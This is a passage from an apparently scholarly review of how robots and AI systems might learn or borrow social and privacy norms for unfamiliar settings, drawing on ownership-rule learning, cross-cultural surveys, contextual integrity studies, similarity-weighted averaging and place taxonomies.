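People teach the robot by correcting it on single objects or by telling it a rule, and a learning program looks for rules that cover the forbidden cases but not the allowed ones. The researchers simulated 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to one of three people, with three hidden rules: no throwing away owned blocks, no picking up person 2's blocks, and no collecting red blocks. When the robot knew the owners and received permissions for all the blocks, the learned rules were right 99.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 94.5% with half of the permissions and 78.7% with a quarter. A robot that assumes everything is allowed would be right 58.3% of the time.

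The robot can also use a norm to infer ownership. If it knows the rule against throwing away owned things and someone stops it from throwing away a mug, it raises its estimate of the probability that the mug has an owner. This could be useful in an unsurveyed setting, since the robot can learn about both the norm and the object from one objection.

The simulated test covered new objects, but in the same workspace with the same people. A new setting can also change what ownership means. Nearly every book in the hospital library belongs to the library, so a rule against picking up owned things would stop a shelving robot from doing its job. Tan and colleagues allow rules about a particular owner, so the robot could learn to make an exception for the library's property, but somebody in the library would have to teach it. They also treat every action that no rule forbids as allowed. They note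 that their system cannot handle borrowing, which is a serious gap in a library.

The ownership rule also covers every combination of mug, wallet, book and owner, because "owned by someone else" is a relation between an object and a person. A designer who listed objects and people as separate features would need an interaction for each pair.

### Contributions learned from answers about robots

In the shop and the ownership experiment, researchers supplied the norms. Finding out what features contribute requires varying them and asking people. Li, Milani and colleagues did this for household robots in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019). They wrote 15 scenarios in which two or three norms conflict and changed key words in them. In one, a robot at a dinner overhears that a guest may be allergic to a dish. The allergy is mild or severe, the guests are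 friends or family, and either the owner or the robot is serving, which makes eight versions. Each respondent read one version of every scenario and rated each possible action from 1 to 7. The researchers kept 301 American and 435 Chinese responses, or roughly 38 American and 54 Chinese raters per version of the allergy scenario.

Some features contributed in the expected direction for both groups. People more strongly wanted the robot to enter the bathroom without knocking when there was a fire than when a pipe had burst. They were less willing to have it hold its side of the hallway when the person coming towards it was elderly or disabled.

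Other contributions depended on a second feature, as the effect of relationship did on country. When the robot had to judge someone's outfit, Chinese respondents rated blunt honesty 4.16 if the outfit belonged to the robot's owner, 4.20 if it belonged to a friend and 5.61 if it belonged to a stranger. For Americans, the relationship made no significant difference. An additive model with one contribution for country and one for relationship would predict the same gap between friend and stranger for both groups, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

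In his master's thesis, *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (2019), Krishnamoorthy used the data from this survey to build a decision tree, a series of branching questions, rather than a simple additive model. He describes each scenario by 11 context features. At each branch, the program picks the question that most reduces the squared error in predicting people's norm ratings. Each leaf holds a priority for each norm, such as safety, privacy or obeying the owner.

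The tree splits first on danger. If there is little danger, it splits next on the robot's goal. For a cleaning robot, the next split is on the number of people present, while for a robot that cares for people, it may be on their relationship to the owner. If there is danger, the tree splits next on location and then, for a private room, on whether there is an emergency. A tree therefore represents interactions directly, since the relationship between people affects the outcome only on some branches. But it contains only the interactions that occur in its data. A hospital library's danger level, task and people would determine its leaf, and its bookshelves would have no effect unless they had affected the outcome in some scenario in the data.

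When the robot encounters a feature value that isn't in the tree, it substitutes the most similar known value. Krishnamoorthy measures similarity with SimRank, a method that treats two items as similar if they are linked to similar items. Here, two values of a feature are similar if they often appear in scenarios alongside other values that are similar. In his example, a guest is cooking in the kitchen, where the robot has only seen its owner cook. The robot replaces "guest" with "owner" and uses the owner's norms.

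The method makes its most important mistakes with people such as owners and guests. It will find them similar because they do the same things in the same rooms, but the robot may have quite different obligations to them, such as obeying the owner's commands. Krishnamoorthy himself gives guests, strangers and owners as examples of people to whom different norms apply in the same place. In the Chinese answers about outfits, substituting a friend for the owner would have caused little error, but substituting a stranger would have been off by about 1.4 points.

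The thesis does not test such substitutions against people's answers. Its experiments ran the system in household scenes built in Minecraft, where it correctly moved a child away from a burning stove before putting out the fire, and measured its memory use and search time on randomly generated scenarios. Guest-in-the-kitchen is a new combination with one new value, and whether its predicted norms are right is an open question.

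### Privacy norms as combinations

Privacy researchers have taken composition further than roboticists have, because one of their main theories comes with a fixed list of features. Contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms of transfer, such as consent or confidentiality. A patient may be happy for a doctor to have their medical records in confidence but object to a boss seeing them. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) makes the strict claim that nobody can tell whether a flow respects people's expectations without knowing the actors, the information and the terms together. If that were literally true of every flow, adding up each feature's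 separate contribution would never work.

The best data for checking this come from smart homes. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) combined 8 devices as senders, 8 recipients, 9 types of information and 13 terms of transfer into 7,488 possible information flows. The subject was always the device's owner. They dropped flows that made little sense, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate, and had 1,731 American adults rate the remaining 3,840 from −2 (completely unacceptable) to +2. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800, about 73 cents a flow.

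Apthorpe and colleagues conclude that the features are not independent. One of their examples is that flows to other devices in the home have positive averages under six terms of transfer and negative ones under five others. This is weak evidence for an interaction, because if a recipient's average is near zero, adding a good or bad term will push the total above or below zero even without one.

A better check is whether the gap between the best and worst terms is the same for every recipient, as it would be if contributions simply added. The gap is 2.59 points for other devices in the home, 2.36 for internet providers, 2.35 for social media accounts and 2.10 for government intelligence agencies. These gaps are fairly close, so most of the effect of the terms seems to be additive for these recipients, though the check is rough because the survey left out some pairings.

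The refrigerator is one of the two least acceptable senders overall, so an additive model would rank it near the bottom for every type of information. But for eating habits it has the highest average of any device, −0.35 against −0.53 to −0.73 for the rest, presumably because information about food is relevant to what a refrigerator does. Apthorpe and colleagues report more generally that people object most to data unrelated to a device's purpose.

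The researchers surveyed every combination they kept and didn't predict any of them from the others. Seven years later, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, used a design that leaves most combinations with few or no ratings. They described each use of people's ChatGPT conversations by seven features, chose a value for each feature at random, and collected 9,000 judgments from 300 American users. Just three of the features, recipient, country and purpose, have 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 combinations.

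Their model adds up the contributions of the seven features, with an adjustment for each respondent. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected how appropriate people found a use. The recipient, the purpose, the type of content and the country had no detectable effect. Tran and colleagues take this to mean that people apply the same baseline to everyone who might get their chats. But the model has no term for combinations of recipient and purpose. People may approve of a hospital using chats to assess mental health and disapprove of a hospital using them to personalise advertising. If these judgments cancel out across the combinations, neither recipient nor purpose will seem to matter on its own.

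Comparing the two surveys gives a crude test of whether a factor's effect in one domain holds in another. Consent raised acceptability in both. The effect of the recipient did not carry over. In the smart-home survey, sending data to an internet provider instead of the owner's family changed the rating significantly in at least 98% of comparisons, but with chatbots it made no difference whether a hospital or a technology company received the data. Part of this difference may arise because the chatbot survey included no family member or other intimate among its recipients. Anonymity changed ratings in under 10% of the smart-home comparisons but mattered for chatbots. However, the smart-home researchers used a very strict significance threshold on small groups of raters and may have missed a modest effect.

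### How many interactions would a survey need?

If some norms depend on a pairing, a designer can survey the pairings, but the number of numbers to estimate grows quickly. Among the smart-home features, one with 8 values needs 7 numbers to describe its separate contribution, and a pair of features with 8 and 13 values needs 7 × 12 = 84 more to describe how they interact.

| The model includes | New terms | Total to estimate | Ratings, at 40 for each total term |
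|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average and separate contributions | 35 | 35 | 1,400 |
| Interactions of two features | 425 | 460 | 18,400 |
| Interactions of three features | 2,324 | 2,784 | 111,360 |
| Interactions of all four features | 4,704 | 7,488 | 299,520 |

These are minimums, and they leave no extra ratings for checking how well the model fits. A model with all the two-way interactions needs about 6% as many ratings as a full survey, so composition greatly reduces the number of ratings needed if three-way interactions are small.

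An ordinary behaviour-setting grid has too few ratings to estimate even the two-way interactions between features. Suppose a designer describes the 15 settings of the American grid with 11 yes/no features. Each behaviour has 15 ratings. An additive model already needs 12 numbers, the overall average and one contribution per feature, and the 55 pairs of features would add 55 more. So a designer who wants to build norms from features has to survey invented scenes that vary the features separately, as Li and colleagues did, instead of reanalysing a grid of whole places.

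Each feature added to a setting's description multiplies the number of possible contexts. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* that m features of w values each give w^m combinations. Their program learns a separate set of rewards for each norm from demonstrations of good behaviour, along with a function that estimates which norms are active in the current context. The amount of computation then grows with the number of norms rather than the number of contexts. They tested the program on a simulated waiter crossing a 15 × 15 grid to a kitchen at a cocktail party, and report that it succeeded.

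If each of ten guests either wants a drink or doesn't, there are 1,024 possible contexts. The norms the waiter had to learn are much simpler: serve the nearest guest who wants something, and otherwise keep away from everyone. "Wants something" is again a relation, this time between a guest and the waiter's job, and it replaces a very large number of interaction terms.

The refrigerator result follows the same pattern. There are 7 × 8 = 56 interaction terms for device and type of information. One feature, whether the device needs the information to function, might replace many of them. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) takes this approach to requests for personal information in conversation. It sorts scenarios by whether the context calls for the information and whether the person asking is entitled to it.

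However, the effects of even two well-chosen features may not add up. Suppose sharing is appropriate only when both conditions hold, and score it 1 if appropriate and 0 if not. The best additive model predicts 0.75 when both hold, 0.25 when one holds and −0.25 when neither does, which leaves a third of the variation unexplained. A cut-off at 0.5 still classifies every case correctly, but the predictions are poor estimates of how strongly people feel. Adding one term for "both" removes the error, and a designer who knows which relations matter has only that one extra term to survey.

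### Scenes with many features at once

Roboticists have since built larger sets of rated scenes in which a program mixes the features. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020) used a game engine to draw 1,000 versions of a living room, randomly varying the number and positions of people, groups and animals. Online raters judged how appropriate various robot actions would be in each version. *GRACE* (2024), which used this data set and an extension of it called MannersDB+, describes each scene by 29 features, including which way people face and whether music is playing. Those features form 406 pairs, and if each feature were a simple yes or no, there would be more than 500 million possible scenes. A test scene that the model hasn't seen is therefore nearly always a new mix of features, but it is still set in the same living room.

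Of the 2026 successors, *StARS* predicts ratings for individual people, using 9,238 annotations from 444 raters in MannersDB+, so it transfers norms between raters more than between places. *Mind the Context* is closer to the courthouse problem. Its data cover a home and five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room, and include ratings from 1 to 5 for nine actions such as mopping, carrying warm food and starting a conversation. The model separates the environment, such as the type of room, from the social situation, such as the people in the room.

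That separation assumes that the people have partly the same effect in every room. The assumption is probably reasonable for vacuuming near a group of people talking, but less so for starting a conversation, which people may welcome in a hallway and resent in a meeting. Another data set, *SocNav1* (2019), suggests that the room and the people do interact. It is a collection of scenes with a robot moving among people, and the researchers told raters that a robot may come closer in a small, crowded room than in a large room with few people. The ratings can't confirm this interaction because the raters were told about it, but a sum of room size and crowding would miss this sort of combination.

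*Mind the Context* uses continual learning, in which a model trains on one environment after another with the goal of retaining what it learned from the earlier ones. Its results therefore mainly concern how well the model learns a new office from that office's own ratings. The same data could be used to test transfer to an unseen setting, for example by leaving the meeting room out of training. Leaving out the home and training on the five offices would be a harder test, since the home is the only one of the six environments that isn't a workplace.

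## Can a new setting borrow norms from settings it resembles?

A designer can also borrow norms from the surveyed settings that most resemble the new one, instead of building them from the new setting's features. Suppose a robot is to work in a clinic's waiting room, which no survey covered, and its makers have ratings for a library, a bus and an airport lounge. A waiting room has something in common with each of them. Price and Bouffard found that people accept certain clusters of behaviours only in certain clusters of settings, so borrowing could recover some of the interactions between behaviour and setting, which the baseline misses entirely.

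### How people handle an unfamiliar setting

People may well do something like this themselves. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) describes the process as a series of steps that she expects to overlap in practice. A person notices cues in a situation, compares it with situations they remember, and puts it in a category. The category brings to mind a script, a stored picture of who does what and in what order, along with the norms that apply. Once a customer recognizes the person approaching her table as a waiter, she expects a menu and knows how to address him and whether to tip.

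These categories have no strict definitions. On one account, people compare a new case with a category's prototype, its most typical member. A convertible counts as a car despite its missing roof because it shares many other important features with a typical car. On another account, people compare the new case with particular cases they remember, called exemplars. A designer could follow the first account by giving the waiting room the norms of the type of place it fits best, or the second by drawing on the norms of several known places.

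Which norms people apply to a new setting depends a lot on which familiar setting they compare it to. Bicchieri notes that Americans generally reject auctions, merit and "first come, first served" for allocating donor kidneys, but accept merit or "first come, first served" for college places. Suppose a clinic has one appointment left today. Patients who compare it to a kidney will want the sickest person to have it, while patients who compare it to a college place may be happy with a queue. Both groups care about fairness but disagree about which known case the appointment resembles.

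People can also carry a script to a place where it doesn't apply. Bicchieri suggests that when she tips in a foreign restaurant, she may be following her restaurant script rather than being generous. If nobody tips there, she has made the same mistake as a robot that borrows norms from the wrong setting.

Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003), in *The Silence of the Library*, tested whether a setting brings its norms to mind automatically. They showed 50 undergraduates a picture of a library or an empty railway platform for 30 seconds, and told some of them that they would visit the place afterwards. The students then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "silent" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for those who saw the library but expected no visit and 578 for those who expected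 to visit the station. The groups didn't differ reliably on unrelated words.

In a second experiment, 69 students read ten words aloud after seeing the same pictures. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, compared with 84.5 for the station group and 84.6 for the group that saw the library without expecting a visit. How often students had visited the library in the past month made no detectable difference.

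These are small effects from small groups, with about 23 students per condition in the second experiment and p-values of 0.02 and 0.03 for the two comparisons. Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003), in *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, tested in two more experiments whether the effect depends on how much people tend to conform, but these were by the same researchers, so they aren't independent replications. Priming research, which studies how a word or picture changes what people do next, has since had a lot of trouble with replication. Scientific American reported on a dispute over failed replications of a different priming result by Dijksterhuis, who replied that focusing on a single phenomenon wouldn't solve the problem. Dai (2023), in the meta-analysis *Priming Behavior*, found a moderate overall effect of priming on behaviour, but an average over many experiments doesn't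 show whether this particular one would replicate.

Every student in the second experiment had visited the setting within the past month. Even if the result is solid, it supports only the step from a recognised setting to its norm, and doesn't test whether people in an unfamiliar setting pick up the norms of a similar one.

*The Search for Predictable Settings* (1985) gives a reason to expect borrowed norms to be less reliable for atypical settings. Participants agreed more about what they would do in a situation when it was typical of its kind and when it constrained people more. The study measured predicted behaviour, not appropriateness ratings, but the two probably go together. If so, a mean rating borrowed for an atypical setting may be the wrong mean, and people in that setting may not agree with each other.

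The most explicit recent account comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, who are mostly at Google DeepMind. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they want AI systems to behave appropriately even in the "long tail" of unlikely contexts. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), they develop the underlying model of human decisions. They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In their model, a person deciding how to behave asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and then "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They credit the last question to March and Olsen.

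In the formal version, a person stores past episodes in a memory M. The present situation supplies a query q, and the person retrieves the most similar memory:

retrieved memory = argmax over m in M of S(m, q)

S measures similarity, and "argmax" means the memory with the highest S. The pattern-completing network then generates an action from that memory and the current observation. For example, someone whose phone rings in the waiting room might remember a librarian's glare and step outside.

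Leibo and colleagues leave S open, saying only that it is a similarity metric. That may be fine for a theory of human decisions, since people already have S, whatever it is, but a designer has to choose one. They also argue for their theory over theories in which people maximise a reward mainly on grounds of parsimony, and they accept that people may struggle in unfamiliar environments. So the theory makes it plausible that resemblance influences how people act, but it gives no estimate of how accurate a borrowed norm would be.

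### A weighted average of known settings

The simplest way to borrow from several settings at once is a similarity-weighted mean. To predict the rating of behaviour b in a new setting n, take

r̂(b, n) = Σ w_s · r(b, s) / Σ w_s

where r(b, s) is the known rating of b in surveyed setting s, and w_s is a number, zero or more, that grows with the similarity between s and n. The sums run over all the surveyed settings.

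Suppose we want to predict the rating for talking aloud on the phone in the clinic waiting room, and the invented ratings on the 0–9 scale are 1 for the library, 4 for the bus and 7 for the airport lounge. One designer thinks of a waiting room as a quiet place where some people feel unwell, so she gives the three settings weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and predicts 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5. Another designer thinks of it as a place where strangers sit with nothing to do until somebody calls them, so he chooses weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and predicts 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.3.

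| Weighting | Library (1) | Bus (4) | Airport lounge (7) | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet place with unwell people | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Strangers waiting their turn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| All settings equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Nearest setting only, first designer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Nearest setting only, second designer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |

A robot that makes phone calls for patients would go into the corridor with a rating of 2.5 and might stay where it is with a rating of 4.3, which is close to the middle of the scale. Both designers have the same ratings and a sensible idea of what a waiting room is.

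With equal weights, the formula gives the baseline, which is the behaviour's average over the surveyed settings. Putting all the weight on one setting copies that setting's norm, which is close to retrieving a single memory in Leibo and colleagues' model. Copying widens the disagreement between the designers, to 1.0 against 4.0.

The formula also always gives a value between the lowest and highest ratings that go into it, so if patients find phoning aloud even less acceptable than library users do, no choice of weights will predict that. And because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, its result doesn't show how closely the new setting resembles the surveyed ones overall. Weights of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would mean that the waiting room is hardly like any surveyed setting, but they still give 2.5.

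A common way to keep the weighted average from hiding a lack of resemblance is to add the behaviour's overall average as an extra entry with a fixed weight. Say the overall average for phoning aloud is 4 and the fixed weight is 0.4. The original weights, which sum to 1, then give (2.5 + 1.6) / 1.4 = 2.9, and the tiny ones, which sum to 0.1, give (0.25 + 1.6) / 0.5 = 3.7. The less the new setting resembles anything in the grid, the closer its prediction is to the behaviour's overall average.

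Nearly all the uncertainty in a borrowed rating comes from the weights, and little comes from sampling noise. With a standard error of 0.32 points per cell, the first designer's prediction has a standard error of 0.32 × √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.22. That is less than the error of a single cell, whereas composing a rating from features raised the standard error to 0.55.

The three known ratings differ widely, with a weighted standard deviation of about 2 points under either designer's weights. This spread is an easily computed sign that the prediction may depend heavily on the choice of weights. If the library, the bus and the lounge all had ratings near 2, changing the weights would barely change the prediction. A robot could store the spread next to the predicted rating and treat a large one as a reason for caution.

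### Where the weights come from

A designer can get weights from how places look, what they are for, what their names mean, or how alike people judge two places to be.

Appearance is the easiest kind of similarity for a robot to judge, because it has a camera and image-recognition networks can already compare scenes. But a clinic waiting room looks much like an airport lounge, with rows of seats and a screen on the wall. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 would give phoning aloud a 5.2, the most permissive prediction so far.

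Comparing settings by function seems to get closer to the reasons behind norms, but somebody has to describe what each place is for and decide how detailed the description should be. A description as broad as "serves the public" would group clinics and libraries with swimming pools, where the norms are different.

Programs can compare the meanings of place names, so this method works for any place with a name. They learn from large amounts of text to represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. The list for "clinic" will be close to those for "hospital", "nurse" and "surgery". This closeness reflects relatedness more than resemblance. An operating theatre is closely related to a waiting room, but its norms for phoning or eating would be a poor guide to the waiting room's.

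Asking people how similar the settings are is slower and may not reduce the number of answers needed. To have 40 raters compare the waiting room with each of the American grid's 15 settings, a designer needs 600 answers. The same number of answers could instead provide about 16 direct ratings for each of the grid's 37 behaviours, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 points. Borrowed ratings are unlikely to be more accurate than that. Similarity judgments make sense only when the list of behaviours is much longer than the list of settings, or when the designer can't list the behaviours in advance.

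People's judgments of similarity also shift with the question. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, modelled similarity as a balance of shared and distinctive features:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of the two things, f measures how prominent a set of features is, θ weights the features they share, and α and β weight the features found only in A and only in B. When α and β differ, similarity isn't symmetric. Tversky found that people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea.

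He also showed that the options people choose from affect which features they compare. Asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, people most often picked Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they most often picked Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, so the first list drew attention to political systems. Replacing Poland with Norway, which is next to Sweden, made geography more obvious. A survey that asks which place is most like a waiting room could have the same problem. People may think about quiet if the options include a church and a library, and about sitting next to strangers if they include a bus and a train.

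Psychologists have also studied borrowing itself, which they call category-based induction. In *Category-Based Induction*, Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990) asked how strongly people think a property of some animals is evidence that others have it. In their model, the evidence is stronger when the animals known to have the property resemble the target category, and when together they cover more of the smallest category that contains both. People therefore judge a property shared by hippos and hamsters to be better evidence about all mammals than one shared by hippos and rhinos.

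The weighted mean does not account for how varied the surveyed settings are. If people dislike loud phone calls in a library, a designer learns little more from finding that they also dislike them in an archive's reading room. If they also dislike them on a bus, the objection is probably more general and more likely to apply in the waiting room. The mean would be low in both cases and would not reflect that the library and the bus together are better evidence.

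A bigger gap between these experiments and norms is that Osherson and colleagues used "blank" properties, such as biological details their participants had no particular beliefs about. That left people with little to go on except overall resemblance. With norms, people can also use reasons. They know why someone shouldn't talk on the phone in a library, and they can ask whether that reason holds in the waiting room.

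This suggests choosing weights separately for each kind of concern. In the Global Study of Everyday Norms, vulgarity depended very little on the setting, so almost any weights will do for vulgar behaviours. For loud behaviours, the relevant settings are those where bystanders need to listen or concentrate, or can't get away. Patients need to listen for their names, which favours the first designer's weights, though perhaps the library should get less than 0.6. For behaviours that might not make sense in a setting, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle, the relevant features are how long people stay and whether they have a table, so the airport lounge may be the better guide.

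### The similarity that matters

All of these measures are proxies for the similarity between two settings' norm profiles, the full columns of ratings. Two settings are good sources for each other if people rate behaviours alike in both, so the ideal weight would compare their profiles directly. A designer can do this for surveyed settings but not for the waiting room, because she is trying to predict its profile.

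A designer can partly address this problem by testing the stand-ins on settings whose profiles are known. The 15 settings of the American grid make 105 pairs. For each pair, she can compute how alike the two places look, how close their names are in meaning and how similar their functions are. She can then use whichever measure best tracks the similarity of the ratings for the waiting room. This assumes that what holds among classrooms, bars and buses also holds for clinics, and because the 105 pairs come from only 15 places, they provide much less evidence than 105 independent observations would. Alternatively, she could survey a handful of behaviours in the waiting room, choosing those that best distinguish libraries from buses and lounges, and use the answers to decide how much weight to give each of those settings when estimating the remaining behaviours.

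The earlier estimates for the American grid allow a rough calculation of how similar two settings' norms need to be before borrowing helps. The interactions have variance W, and their standard deviation, √W, is somewhere between 1.3 and 2 points. If the designer knows how strict the waiting room is overall and otherwise predicts only from each behaviour's average, her typical miss is √W, ignoring the small error in those averages.

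If a researcher copies the norm from the nearest setting and corrects for strictness, the error is the difference between the two settings' interactions. The variance of this error is 2W(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the interactions and W is the error variance if she ignores the resemblance. Copying has the smaller error variance only if ρ is above 0.5.

She can also add a fraction ρ of the neighbour's interaction to the behaviour's average. The error variance is then W(1 − ρ²), which is never larger than W.

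| Correlation of interactions (ρ) | Behaviour averages only | Copy the nearest setting | Add a fraction ρ of its interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3–2.0 | 1.6–2.5 | 1.3–2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3–2.0 | 1.3–2.0 | 1.1–1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.3–2.0 | 0.8–1.3 | 0.8–1.2 |

The errors are in points on the 0–9 scale. One closely similar setting could cut the error by about 40%, but a vaguely similar one barely helps. Copying all of another setting's norms is a mistake, which a robot makes when its software classifies the waiting room as a library and applies the library's norms. Malle and colleagues' respondents accepted prescriptions from other scenes only about half the time, though the researchers had picked distinct scenes. Grouping settings into broad classes carries the same risk.

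### Finding the established counterpart

The internet kept producing settings with no norms of their own, so privacy scholars have had to argue about whether to borrow norms from older ones. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that when people bank, shop, worship or look for jobs online, the norms of those activities should follow them. She rejects the idea that "online" is a single new setting that needs its own rules. A customer can reasonably expect the same rules about her information whether she deals with her bank at a branch, by phone or on a website. Amazon started without a physical shop but was still recognisably a bookshop, so it could borrow the norms of bookshops.

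For online activities with no obvious counterpart, Nissenbaum recommends looking for a close analogue in function or purpose rather than in the actions people perform. Typing a query into a search engine isn't much like using a library catalogue, but people do both to research a subject or satisfy their curiosity, and liberal democracies generally let them do so unobserved. She concludes that search histories should be strictly confidential, and that search companies should perhaps delete them promptly, as many public libraries do with their records. She describes time on a social network as a mixture of home life, friendship, politics and work, which is closer to a weighted mean of several settings than to a single counterpart.

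When a setting has no analogue, she derives norms from the purposes of the activity. Her example is a politician's website where citizens can respond. No existing rule covers the traces that visitors leave, but the site is meant to encourage frank discussion, and people who expect monitoring will be less frank. A designer could do the same for a robot in a setting unlike any in the grid, but the result would be an argument about what the norm should be, with no ratings to support it.

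Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that the method doesn't settle which counterpart is right. He asks readers to imagine a neutral judge deciding a privacy case against a company like Google. The privacy scholars compare Google to a public library. Google is more likely to describe its users as consumers of a service, or as the product it offers advertisers. Advertisers and the people whose pages appear in the results would probably describe the setting differently. Diamantis worries that all these descriptions are accurate in a way and can't be reconciled, and he expects the side with better lawyers to win more often. He also cites the sociologist James Rule, who argued that conscientious analysts could apply Nissenbaum's theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions, as the two designers did with the waiting room.

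His other objection is that an analogy brings along norms that nobody meant to borrow. When he took his son to get a library card, he had to hand over his driver's licence, and giving a false identity would have been a felony. If a search engine is like a library, perhaps Google may demand identification before every search.

Nissenbaum's own test answers most of the objection about identification. A library checks who people are so that it can get its books back, a reason that doesn't apply to a search engine, which lends nothing. A designer can apply the same test to the waiting room and leave out any library norm whose purpose doesn't apply there.

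The filter works only if people agree on the purpose, so it doesn't settle the dispute over counterparts. Bicchieri describes the same problem in negotiations. When people are unsure how to behave, they rely on situations that seem similar, and different groups choose different comparisons that favour them, often without noticing. A clinic that wants its robot to announce special offers, for example, might compare its waiting room to an airport lounge.

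Diamantis concedes that Nissenbaum's theory may still be the best one available. His judge also has a harder job than a robot's designer, because the judge must decide which norm ought to govern, while the designer mostly needs to know what people there expect. If the clinic's managers and patients disagree about what the waiting room resembles, the designer can ask both groups to rate a few loud behaviours in it. Researchers could check the library analogy similarly, by asking people to rate the sharing of borrowing records and the sharing of search histories with the same recipients.

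## Do taxonomies of places fill the gaps?

A taxonomy sorts things into classes, and those classes into wider ones. A noodle bar is a restaurant, a restaurant is an eating place, and an eating place is an indoor public place. Tversky and Hemenway (1984) note that such hierarchies let people infer facts about a set from what they know about a larger set that contains it. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, also lists inference as a common function of sorting things into categories. A designer who can place a new setting in a class doesn't have to choose similarity weights for every surveyed setting.

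In the simplest version, each class stores some norms. To find the norm for a behaviour, a program starts at the setting and moves up the hierarchy until it reaches a class with an entry for that behaviour. Suppose "indoor public place" has the entries "no shouting" and "no eating", its subclass "eating place" has "eating is fine", and the subclass below that, "restaurant", has "wait to be seated". A new noodle bar with no entries of its own then inherits "wait to be seated" from restaurants, "eating is fine" from eating places and "no shouting" from indoor public places. It does not inherit the ban on eating, because the program finds the more specific entry first.

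Customers at this noodle bar may seat themselves. A designer who knows that can add an exception for the noodle bar, and the robot will stop waiting at the door. But people usually find out about exceptions by asking or watching, and nobody has done either in an unsurveyed setting. Inheriting a norm from a class therefore means predicting that the new setting is a typical member of that class. The baseline from the held-out setting test, which is each behaviour's average over all surveyed settings, is the same kind of prediction for the widest class, the one that contains every setting.

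### Three kitchens

Suppose a designer has norms for home kitchens and restaurant kitchens, but the robot will work in a community centre's kitchen. The entries below are plausible examples, not survey results.

| Norm | Home | Restaurant | Community centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of someone carrying a hot pan | Holds | Holds | Inherits |
| Have clean hands before touching food | Holds | Holds, strictly | Inherits, but the force is unclear |
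| Ask before coming in | Guests seldom need to | Outsiders must | Depends on who has booked the room |
| Throw out food that is past its date | Ask the owner | Do it | Unclear, since the food may belong to an absent group |
| Help the cook without an invitation | Often welcome | Unwelcome in a rush | Depends on the group |

The first two norms exist because nearly any kitchen contains hot things and food that people will eat. The others depend on who owns the food and whose job the cooking is, which can't be inferred from the word "kitchen". If the designer stores only what home and restaurant kitchens have in common, the robot gets a short, fairly safe list. If she copies everything from homes, the robot will walk in on a catering team without asking.

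The community centre's kitchen is both a kind of kitchen and part of a community centre. Tversky and Hemenway distinguish taxonomies, which organise things by kind, from "partonomies", which divide a thing into its parts. Some norms pass from a whole to its parts, such as leaving a room clean for the next group that has booked it, but others don't. Customers may enter a restaurant but usually not its kitchen, so a program that treats "part of" as "kind of" could wrongly conclude that they may enter the kitchen too.

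### What the existing taxonomies sort by

A year before their paper on parts, Tversky and Hemenway published a taxonomy of everyday scenes. It divides scenes into indoors and outdoors, then into categories such as home, school and beach, and then into more specific kinds of each. They also collected the activities people considered appropriate to scenes at each level, which brings this taxonomy closer to norms than any other taxonomy of everyday places. But a list of appropriate activities consists mostly of permissions, and the robot also needs prohibitions.

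Tversky and Hemenway identified a basic level in their taxonomy, the level people prefer when they name or think about a scene. The idea comes from research on objects, in which Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) found that basic categories, such as "chair", are the widest ones whose members share many attributes, have similar shapes and call for similar movements. If that carries over to places, "restaurant" should be a better class to inherit norms from than "indoor place", because people do much the same things in most restaurants, though they may still disagree about how loudly one can talk in them.

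Computer vision researchers needed categories to label photographs. *Places* (2016) took its list from an earlier image collection called SUN. The SUN team went through 70,000 terms from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and selected those that could complete a phrase such as "I am in a place" or "let's go to the place". They then merged synonyms and separated different environments with the same name, such as the inside and outside of a church, which left about 900 categories. The team separated these environments because they look different, but the separation is also useful for norms, since people behave differently in a churchyard and in the nave.

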